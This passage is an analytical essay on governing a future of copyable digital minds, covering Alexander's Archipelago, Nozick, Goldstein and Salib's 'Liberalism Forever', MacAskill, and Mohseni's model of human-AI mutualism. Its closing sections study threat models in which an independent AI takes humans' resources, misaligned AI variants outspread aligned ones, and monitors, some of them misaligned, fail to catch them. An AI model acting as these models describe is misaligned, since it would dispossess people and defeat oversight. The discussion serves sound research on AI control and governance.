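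So this competition selects partly for good lives and partly for skill at attracting, keeping and raising members. The two can go together. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's current blog, predicts that the beliefs that win will lead people to raise many children in happy households and teach them to succeed. But children may also stay out of fear, and newcomers may choose a place because of its promises, much as El and Zou's simulated customers chose products they could not inspect. Departures are better evidence than arrivals of what a community is like, provided people can leave.

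Hanson might welcome much of this, since cultures could differ, refuse outside influence and die out. UniGov's limits on unwanted media would help keep them distinct. But the compulsory class would expose every child to the same official view of the world, which could make the communities' values converge.

### People who find it hard to leave

The free ticket that everyone gets may be of little use to a child whose parents have taught her to dread the outside world. An article in The American Conservative asks whether a person born into a religious cult is really free to go just because nobody physically stops them. UniGov relies on the class to address this, but a few hours with an official may do little to counter years with a family that calls the official wicked. The legal scholar Janet Halley observes in *Culture Constrains* that raising children in any culture also instills that culture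 in them. UniGov's teachers have a culture too, so a neutral account of the other islands would be hard to write. Nozick foresaw that some parents would object strongly to an outsider telling their children about a sexually free community a hundred miles away.

UniGov couldn't tell from the number of people who leave whether the children are afraid. If nobody ever leaves, the children may be as content as Kukathas's fisherman, or they may be too frightened to say they aren't. UniGov would have to look inside the community to find out. It would also have to define coercion. Parents who vow never again to speak to a daughter if she leaves have used no force, but they have made her choose between her freedom and her family. If UniGov punished them, it would be regulating conversations at home. Burning their city would also hurt other children who might want to leave.

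Norton thinks a right to leave is real only if everyone has an education and some way to make a living outside. UniGov provides some education but not a livelihood. A member of a commune who has shared all her earnings for thirty years may own nothing, and a member of a harsher community may have debts. *Two Constructions of Libertarianism* describes places where children inherit their parents' debts by custom. Nozick suggests that people could sign a contract when they join, requiring the community to compensate members who object if it changes its rules. They could use the money to move. This would help careful adults who join from outside, but not people born in the community.

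In Astral Codex Ten's *Should Strong Gods Bet On GDP*, Alexander guesses that money is the main reason so few Americans move to live among people who share their values. He estimates that fewer than 10% belong to a close community of this kind, even on a generous definition, and thinks many more might try it if they no longer needed ordinary jobs. But in an earlier essay, he noted that hardly any Americans, including the rich, emigrate for political reasons, and he attributed this to friends and family as well as property and jobs. Wealth would remove only some of those ties, so many people might still stay where they are.

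A large community can also keep people because of its size. Sarah Constantin points out that big cities, shared languages and common technical standards are more useful when more people use them, so people who leave lose these benefits. Nozick mentions an extreme case in which a community's total benefits rise with the square of its membership, so each member's share is proportional to the community's size. In that case, if a community of a million people wasted 30% of its benefits through bad government, a perfectly governed breakaway group would need more than 700,000 people to make its members better off than before.

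Few groups could organise a departure on that scale. Constantin therefore thinks that members of large institutions are often better off using "voice", the economist Albert Hirschman's term for trying to change an organisation from within by voting, complaining or persuading. UniGov doesn't guarantee members a voice. A community can be an absolute monarchy, and if its size makes leaving too difficult, its members are stuck there with no say in how it is run. UniGov could limit the size of communities or require the largest ones to hold elections, but both would go well beyond protecting the right to leave.

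### A war by agreement

Suppose all the adults in two communities want to fight each other, like the two bored generals in Suits's fable. Alexander bans war to protect communities from invasion, and does not discuss a war that both sides want. A ban on war between communities would not be enough to stop them, because if UniGov refused permission, the two could merge under a charter that allowed fighting, and the fighting would then be an internal matter.

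The right to leave would change the war more than the ban would. A soldier who no longer wanted to fight could walk to an embassy and fly out, so the losing army might dissolve long before anyone destroyed it. The right to leave resembles the mountaineer's safe word in this way. Fighters who wanted a risk they could not escape would have to give up that right until the war ended. Nozick's framework seems to allow that, but UniGov's rules do not.

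Even if all the soldiers were willing, UniGov would have two reasons to intervene in a war. First, children in the war zone can't consent. Second, if the winner took the loser's land, the war would reward whatever made an army effective, and the neighbours would have to live beside a larger and more experienced army. UniGov could remove the children and forbid the winner to keep any territory. The fighters would still risk death and could win honour, but victory would not help their community spread.

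### Communities that copy their members

All these cases assume that members take decades to raise. Even the Amish grow by only about 3.5% a year, so a community that grew by 5% a year through attracting newcomers could outpace them for as long as there were enough people to attract. Digital minds would change this. Suppose that one community grows by 5% a year by attracting people and another grows by 20% by copying its members, and that each starts with 100 members. After 20 years the first has

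100 × 1.05²⁰ ≈ 265 members,

and the second has

100 × 1.20²⁰ ≈ 3,834.

The copying community then holds about 94% of the total. If it had started at a hundredth of the other's size, it would have caught up in about 35 years.

Free exit doesn't prevent this. Suppose that 5% of the copying community's members move to the other community every year and stop copying themselves there. The copying community still grows by 15% a year, and in the long run it holds two-thirds of the total. In most places, losing 5% of residents every year would be a sign of serious problems, yet this community would outnumber the one its members left for. Nozick's filter stops working well once a community can replace the people who leave.

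The copying community could also make people less likely to leave. Nozick considers a related problem early in his argument, where he supposes that each person can bring a world and its inhabitants into existence by imagining them. The inhabitants can then leave for worlds of their own. The creator could cheat by imagining people who want nothing more than to live in that world, even as "abject slaves". Nozick therefore forbids creators to give people a history or character from which, as far as the creators know, it follows that they will most want to stay.

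He could treat this as a technical detail because nobody can create people to order in the real world, which he lists as one of the main differences between his imaginary worlds and actual communities. Software minds would largely remove that difference. A community could copy only its most devoted members, or edit new copies to be devoted. Nobody would need to threaten them to keep them from leaving, and UniGov's embassy would stay open but empty.

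Copying also creates a loophole in the right to leave. If a member moves out but the community keeps a saved file of her mind, it can run the file and have her back. It might also claim that the restarted copy must honour agreements the original signed. Nozick accepts that everyone might sign away their freedom, but says the framework would start working again when the next generation came of age. Copies would not restart it in this way, because they begin as adults who remember signing.

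### What UniGov would have to control

Protecting everyone else's islands may not be enough if UniGov lets the copying community grow. The smaller community in the example has lost nothing in absolute terms and has more than doubled, but several of UniGov's own rules favor larger groups. UniGov gives a ship to any group with enough supporters, so a community that could produce supporters at will could claim most of the unsettled land. The capital has to admit anyone, so copies could fill it. If UniGov were democratic, 94% of the population could vote to abolish its protections.

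A narrow response would be to stop allocating land, votes and places in the capital by headcount. UniGov could give each community a fixed share of new territory regardless of its size. This would remove much of the reward for copying, but the copying community could split into a hundred communities, each with its own charter. UniGov would then have to judge whether communities were truly separate.

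UniGov could also make copying more expensive. Suppose the copying community spends all its surplus on new copies, and UniGov requires it to give each copy an independent fund worth three times what the copy cost to make. Each copy then costs four times as much, and growth falls from 20% to 5%. Unhappy copies could also use the money to buy hardware elsewhere, which a free ticket would have to cover for a digital mind. But devoted copies could hand their funds back, and the community could spend the money on more copies.

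A direct limit would be harder to evade. In a footnote on parents who choose their children's traits, Nozick suggests that a government could keep the numbers of boys and girls equal by having clinics pair each couple who wanted a boy with one who wanted a girl. If more couples wanted boys, they would pay others to have girls. UniGov could similarly let the copying community add members only as fast as the other communities grew, which would give the copying community a reason to pay the others to grow. Nozick admits that such a ratio would be harder to maintain in a purely libertarian system.

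UniGov would therefore need rules on how fast communities copy minds, what they do with saved files, and how far they may design a copy to want to stay. The rule on design would be the most intrusive, because inspectors would have to examine minds and decide whether their loyalty came from editing, from careful selection, or from simply liking the place. Selection would be the hardest to judge, since a community that copied only its happiest members might have done nothing else wrong.

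Unifixion's *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* defends UniGov by comparing it with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The paper argues that the agency has had some success because it sticks to one task, and that states would stop trusting it if activists used it to promote other causes. The comparison supports giving UniGov few aims. It is less reassuring about UniGov's power, because communities can't ignore UniGov the way the strongest states can ignore the agency. UniGov would also have a harder inspection task, since a mind designed to be content is much harder to recognise than the uranium nuclear inspectors look for.

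UniGov was close to being a singleton from the start, since it had the only military and could destroy any community that defied it. It seemed small because it had few reasons to act. Once there were digital minds, it could still leave religion, work and family life to the communities, and in that sense remain a modest guardian. But it would need access to every computer on every island, and a government with that much access would be hard to call anything less than a full singleton. A community that objected could not leave, because the right of exit applies only between islands.

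## Markets and elections carried into the far future

Liberal democracies already contain fierce rivalries without a government that inspects every mind. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that people should extend this arrangement into space. Firms would keep competing for customers and parties for office, and elected governments would correct market failures. They imagine humans and AIs on countless planets, some of which mostly govern themselves. Layers of federations would link the planets, with wider federations imposing weaker requirements.

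Goldstein and Salib leave open what the best future would contain and ask which institutions are most likely to lead to a good one. Many writers on the long-term future fear that small early mistakes will become permanent. Goldstein and Salib compare these writers to Karl Marx, who saw wages under pressure and capital gathering in a few hands, and predicted a crisis that only the end of capitalism could resolve. The trends were real, but Marx did not foresee how markets and voters would respond. Growth raised wages, and elected governments built welfare states. Someone who would have mined coal in the nineteenth century might have worked as an ultrasound technician in the twentieth, a job nobody could have predicted.

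One failed forecast is limited evidence about the next. Nineteenth-century workers also had bargaining power because factories and armies could not operate without them, and advanced AI might take that power away.

Goldstein and Salib examine the assumptions behind the standard arguments for markets and democracy, and ask whether advanced AI, explosive industrial growth or space settlement would make them false. One argument for voting is that crowds can be wiser than individuals. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Goldstein and Salib concede that this argument will weaken, because a vote would add little to a single very accurate AI forecast. They think most of the other arguments will hold or grow stronger.

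### Planners, monopolies and pollution

Markets use knowledge that no planner has. An AI could process far more data than Soviet planners could, but people often cannot say what they would give up for something until they face a price. Economists have also proved that, under ideal conditions, a competitive market leaves no way to make anyone better off without making someone else worse off, so even a perfect AI planner could not improve on it for everyone. Goldstein and Salib therefore focus on how far real markets would fall short of the ideal.

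One shortfall comes from externalities, costs or benefits to people outside a deal, such as the smoke from a factory. A larger population could mean more victims, but Goldstein and Salib point out that most harms are local. A careless driver endangers only people nearby, whereas a scientific discovery can help everyone. They also expect AI to make harm easier to measure and tax, and to make it cheaper for victims and polluters to bargain.

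This is convincing for smoke and car crashes, but less so for the dangers that worry Schwitzgebel and Carlsmith. One fast-copying lineage could spread everywhere, and a government destroyed by a catastrophe can't collect a tax.

Monopoly is the other main shortfall, and space could make it much worse.

### Who would own the stars

The philosopher Will MacAskill warns of a "seizers keepers" rule in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Under this rule, the first country or company to grab a resource keeps it indefinitely. The sun gives off at least a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a company that captured a thousandth of the sun's output would have at least a million times the energy that reaches the Earth. It could then outgrow every rival without attacking anyone.

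Goldstein and Salib answer that first owners seldom keep their lead. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel began with enormous advantages, but neither dominates world markets today. Owners can profit by selling to whoever will make the best use of a resource. If they hoard it, other people have a reason to invent a substitute. A government can also break up a company that grows too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

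Two differences weaken the comparison between Standard Oil and a company that controlled most of the solar system's energy. Standard Oil faced a government much stronger than itself, while the future company might be stronger than any government. Other fuels could also replace oil, but nothing can replace energy in general.

It is also unclear how far trade would spread ownership. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that two owners may have nothing to trade if each wants as much as possible, values every galaxy equally and does not mind waiting, because one owner could gain a galaxy only if the other lost it. Goldstein and Salib reply that the owners could still specialise. If one developed better engines and the other better computers, both could reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range. This is a good reason to expect trade to continue, but the first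 claimant could profit from all of that trade without giving up any galaxies.

Goldstein and Salib favour clear, individual property rights over medium-sized portions of space, even if the first to arrive gets them. They argue against common ownership because people have little reason to develop what everybody owns. If space were divided equally among all persons, anyone with a large project would need the consent of a great many owners, each of whom could hold out for more money.

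These are good arguments for clear titles, but not for giving the titles to whoever arrives first. That rule would reward colonists for burning resources to get there sooner, as in Hanson's race. If governments could enforce titles at such distances, they could auction them before anyone set off, which would give owners the same security without the race.

MacAskill would rather postpone the decision. He suggests agreements that take effect only once the space economy reaches a certain size, such as 1% of the Earth's. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, he also proposes building international support for a reading of the Outer Space Treaty that would make grabs for space resources clearly illegal. He wants new laws and institutions to lapse unless people renew them. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite network, began with interim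 agreements. Its founders started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary terms made other countries more willing to join the United States.

### Why elections might still work

Elections let people correct mistakes even if voters know little about policy, because they only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more as the future becomes harder to predict and as longer lifespans let dictators keep bad policies in place for centuries. But elections can correct only what a later government can change, and no government could call back a settlement ship that had left years earlier at close to the speed of light.

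Elections also encourage leaders to provide things that benefit everyone. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend on staying in power. If the ruler depends on 1,000 generals and officials, each can receive $1 million. If the ruler needs 50 million voters, the same sum comes to only $20 each, so spending it on a flood barrier worth $50 to every voter would win more support. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason for this incentive to weaken in a larger civilisation.

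Another of their arguments comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. When the poor threaten to revolt, the rich can promise to share their wealth, but the poor expect them to break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible because the rich cannot easily take the vote back.

The rich would have less reason to make that concession if revolt became impossible, and AI could make revolts much easier for a government to detect and suppress. Goldstein and Salib reply that cheap new weapons might make citizens more dangerous to their rulers, and that poor AI agents might demand redistribution too. The second possibility should not reassure humans much, since the AIs could win benefits for themselves alone.

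### Viatopia and the long reflection

Goldstein and Salib call two popular proposals for the future "faint-heartedly liberal", meaning that they sound liberal in the abstract but might not be in practice. The first is viatopia, MacAskill's term for an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. The second is the long reflection, promoted by MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord, a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what to aim for before doing anything irreversible.

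MacAskill thinks people should aim for a waystation called a viatopia because past generations' utopias usually look terrible to their descendants. He also thinks solving the most urgent problems one at a time would not be enough when superintelligent AI creates many huge problems at once. A viatopia would have wealth, knowledge, little risk of catastrophe and ways for better arguments to win.

A footnote in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome. Goldstein and Salib worry that aiming for a threshold could justify a coup. Suppose a well-meaning group has a 20% chance of seizing power and creating a society worth 50% of the physical maximum, while liberal institutions would certainly produce one worth 45%. If a failed coup leaves nothing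 of value, the attempt is worth 0.2 × 50% = 10% on average, but it offers the only chance of reaching the threshold.

MacAskill's definitions weaken this example. By "best feasible" he means an outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today, which may be far below the physical maximum. If it is worth 80% of that maximum, the threshold is 40% and the liberal society meets it. MacAskill also treats an outcome as the whole history of a society, so people who think a dictator could never create a nearly ideal future can rule out the coup. But the definition still provides no way to choose between a guaranteed near miss and an unlikely success. Someone who compared expected values would choose the liberal society without needing a threshold.

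The objection to the long reflection is that economic growth could transform society before the debate ends. At 3% a year, an economy becomes about 370 times as large in 200 years. To finish its debate first, a society would have to prevent such changes, perhaps by banning space settlement or AI development. Goldstein and Salib say that if ordinary public debate is enough for the long reflection, liberal societies have been doing it for centuries.

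MacAskill had already acknowledged that the reflection might be short, because superintelligent AI could do an enormous amount of thinking quickly. Goldstein and Salib ask what would happen if the AI reached conclusions most people rejected. Forcing people to obey would be illiberal, but if the AI could only argue its case, it might persuade hardly anyone.

A brief delay in claiming other star systems seems easier to defend than either extreme. Earth's economy could keep growing in the meantime, and voters would keep the power to correct a mistake before ships made it permanent. Goldstein and Salib value that power so highly that their argument supports some delay.

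MacAskill lists Nozick's framework and Alexander's Archipelago as possible viatopias. In MacAskill's own version, the best societies win out over time because people freely choose them, so copied members would undermine that version as they do Archipelago.

### Voters that can be copied

Goldstein and Salib accept that copying could also break elections. Giving each person one vote works partly because children are expensive to raise and parents cannot control how they will vote. AIs would be much cheaper to produce, and their makers could tune their preferences, so whoever bought the most computing power could create the most votes. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) describes an extreme case, a "fission-fusion monster" that can divide into many people and merge again at will. It could divide just before an election to ensure its favourite candidate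 won. But if all the copies had to share one vote, those that wanted to go on living separately would have almost no say.

Copied voters would also remove a ruler's incentive to provide public goods. A ruler who needed 50 million votes could get them from the handful of people who owned the machines running the copies, and paying off that group would again be cheaper than building a flood barrier.

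Goldstein and Salib suggest several remedies. A government could deny the vote to AIs that merely carry out an owner's wishes, limit how fast AIs reproduce, or require random variation in the political views of new ones. It could also cap the share of votes that AIs hold. Many of these rules would have to be in a constitution, or the first majority that disliked them could repeal them.

Capping AIs' share of the vote would help less than it seems. Suppose AIs hold a quarter of all votes however many of them exist. If they all vote the same way, they can win with just over a third of the human vote. AI factions would also still compete to copy themselves, because a larger faction would get more of the AI vote. A faction that multiplied until it made up 90% of AIs would control 22.5% of all votes.

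Capping digital minds' votes also raises a problem of fairness. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider digital minds whose claims to resources and influence might be stronger than any human's. If such minds made up most of the population, a cap would deny most citizens an equal vote. MacAskill expects that without a cap, digital beings with full political rights would soon hold almost all the voting power. With a digital majority, no rule could protect both human control and political equality.

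### What the rivalry would reward

If governments can solve the copying problem, competition under liberal institutions will still have real stakes. A bankrupt owner loses the firm, and a defeated minister loses office and the chance to carry out policies that may have taken decades to prepare. Redistribution would keep the owner from starving but, unlike a rescue, would not restore the firm. These contests have limits, and Goldstein and Salib would keep most of the ones in place today.

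It is harder to say which traits would spread. Firms and parties do well by pleasing customers and voters. This rewards invention and good service, but El and Zou found that it can also reward exaggeration when nobody can check the claims.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives a more hopeful result. Suppose a doctor consults AI models from several drug companies, each biased towards its maker's product. Each bias comes at the expense of the other companies, so the biases cancel out on average. Under the right conditions, competition between the companies then lets the doctor do as well as with a single model designed only to benefit patients. This requires the biases to offset one another, so a bias that every company shared, such as towards prescribing more drugs of any kind, would remain.

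Economists' proofs that markets are efficient take people and their wants as given, so they don't cover the possibility that the customers will change. If minds that do nothing but work came to own 99% of the wealth, an efficient market would mainly supply what those minds wanted, and someone judging by efficiency alone would have no reason to object.

Goldstein and Salib accept part of this. They say their case does not depend much on moral progress, because markets can serve welfare even when everyone in them is selfish. They reject Carlsmith's assumption that a good future needs some power in the hands of agents who care about what is good. But by welfare they mean people getting what they prefer. They admit that if welfare consists of things like pleasure, art or friendship, a future whose values became fixed early would be more worrying. Value erosion is worrying for the same reason,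 and their efficiency arguments do not address it.

### When AI no longer needs people

Markets and elections also need participants to obey the rules even when they could profit by breaking them. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks whether people could rely on a much more capable AI to keep dealing with them on good terms.

In the model, humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources that belonged entirely to humans before AI. AI makes these resources more productive in human hands. If they become five times as productive, humans need only a fifth of them to be as well off as before.

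The AI does not care about people and wants the rest for its own goals. Let *θ* be its independence, the fraction of its normal productivity that it would keep without human help. If it takes everything and works alone, it produces *θ* times its maximum output. If it leaves humans a share *x* and they keep helping, it produces 1 − *x* times the maximum. It therefore gains from the exchange only if

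1 − *x* > *θ*, or *x* < 1 − *θ*.

Humans are better off than before AI only if their share of resources, *x*, is above 0.2. The AI will give up at most 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is its independence, so exchange can benefit both sides only while *θ* is below 0.8. For example, when *θ* is 0.7, the AI will give up as much as 30% of resources, and any share between 20% and 30% benefits both sides. When *θ* is 0.9, it will give up at most 10%, half of what humans need. This assumes that a fifth of resources is also enough to keep human workers and institutions running.

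The AI's overall capability doesn't affect this limit, because an AI that became a thousand times as productive would produce a thousand times as much with or without human help. Human productivity does affect it. If AI made resources fifty times as productive when people used them, people would need only 2% of the resources, and exchange could protect people until the AI's independence reached 0.98. But no increase in human productivity could protect people from a fully independent AI, which would lose output on every unit of resources it left to them.

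Even below the limit, people might get a bad deal, because bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if talks broke down. Suppose people can keep working with a twentieth of all resources. In the fivefold example, Mohseni's formula for human welfare, 1 − *e*^(−5*x*), then puts their welfare at about 35% of its level before AI. If they would lose at least two-thirds of their former welfare in a breakdown, an AI with overwhelming bargaining power could hold them at 35%, even if it depended on them completely.

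If several AIs competed for human partners, their bids could raise the human share to 1 − *θ* but no higher. If several human groups could supply what the AI needs, however, it could play them off against one another until each got no more than it would have after a breakdown. Humans would have more leverage if they controlled the supply together, but that would be a cartel, which a liberal government would normally break up. If a small group controlled the supply, only that group would have the leverage.

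Salib and Goldstein proposed protecting people by giving AIs the legal right to own property and make contracts, so that AIs would gain more from trade than from conflict. Mohseni replies that this works only while trade with humans is worth more to an AI than breaking the rules. People could also threaten to do damage. If they could destroy a fraction *γ* of the AI's maximum output, it might leave them any share below 1 − *θ* + *γ*. For a fully independent AI, *θ* is 1, so it would leave humans more than a fifth only if *γ* were above 0.2. But if its maximum output grew tenfold while the damage people could do stayed the same, a *γ* of 0.3 would fall to 0.03.

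### Who enforces the rules among unequals

People without leverage would depend on AI that cared about them, and selection could remove that care. Suppose aligned variants of an AI leave humans a fifth of resources, misaligned variants leave them nothing, and each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps. The misaligned variants keep 25% more, so they spread unless somebody penalises them.

If monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability *q* and take away a fraction *σ* of its resources, misaligned variants spread whenever *σ* × *q* is less than 0.2. Monitors who confiscated half of a variant's resources would have to catch at least 40% of misaligned variants to stop the spread. Mohseni counts any loss as a sanction, including customers leaving or a developer retiring the model, so markets could impose some of these sanctions if customers could see the misalignment.

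AI monitors could themselves be misaligned, which would weaken detection. Suppose they catch 80% of misaligned variants when all the monitors are aligned, and this rate falls in proportion to the share of monitors that are misaligned. If a caught variant again loses half its resources, misaligned variants die out if they start as less than half of the population and take over if they start as more than half. If fully aligned monitors catch only 50%, misaligned variants take over from any starting share above a fifth. Lo and Zhao likewise found that selection favours helpful AI only while selection depends on people directing support to the systems that help.

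*Liberalism Forever* gives a partial answer by suggesting that AI may never act as one party. If citizens own obedient AIs, a government that taxes those AIs still needs its citizens' cooperation. Goldstein and Salib contrast this with Gulf states that own their oil and so depend little on taxpayers. Mohseni can accept this answer, because obedient AIs are already aligned with their owners. The danger is then that those owners will not care about everyone else.

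Billions of AIs that owned themselves might want courts to protect them from one another, as Hanson expects ems to. An AI that robbed humans might then have to fear other AIs. This could be the best hope for liberal institutions among unequals, but AIs could respect one another's property and not humans', much as settlers in many colonies upheld property law among themselves on land they had taken from its inhabitants.

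Mohseni's conclusions also depend on assumptions that could be wrong. AI might always need people for something, or its goals might be modest enough to satisfy without taking anything from humans. These possibilities make the outcome uncertain, but a constitution cannot bring them about.

The losers in Przeworski's elections can fight or withhold something, but humans who could do neither would need capable AIs that wanted to enforce the rules for them. Mohseni therefore recommends binding AIs to future terms while people can still halt the transition to independent AI, because any later agreement would reflect the AIs' greater bargaining power. The limits on AI voting and copying that Goldstein and Salib suggest would also have to be set that early, since AIs that already held most of the votes and wealth would have little reason to accept them.
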